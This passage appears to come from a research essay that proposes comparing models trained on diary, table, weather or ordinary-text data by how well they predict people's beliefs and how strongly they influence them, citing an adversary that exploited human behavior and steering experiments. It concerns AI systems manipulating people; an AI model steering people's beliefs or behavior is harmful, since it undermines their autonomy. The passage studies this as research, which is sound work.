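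The two measures might give different results. A diary model that influenced people more but predicted their beliefs no better would resemble Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which exploited behavior without any information about minds. If the table and diary models matched the weather model on both measures while the model trained on ordinary text did better, that would be good evidence for allowing population data, at least in models of that size. The researchers could also train a model on the results of behavior-change trials. The steering experiments suggest that this model would influence people more than the diary model, even if it predicted their beliefs no better.
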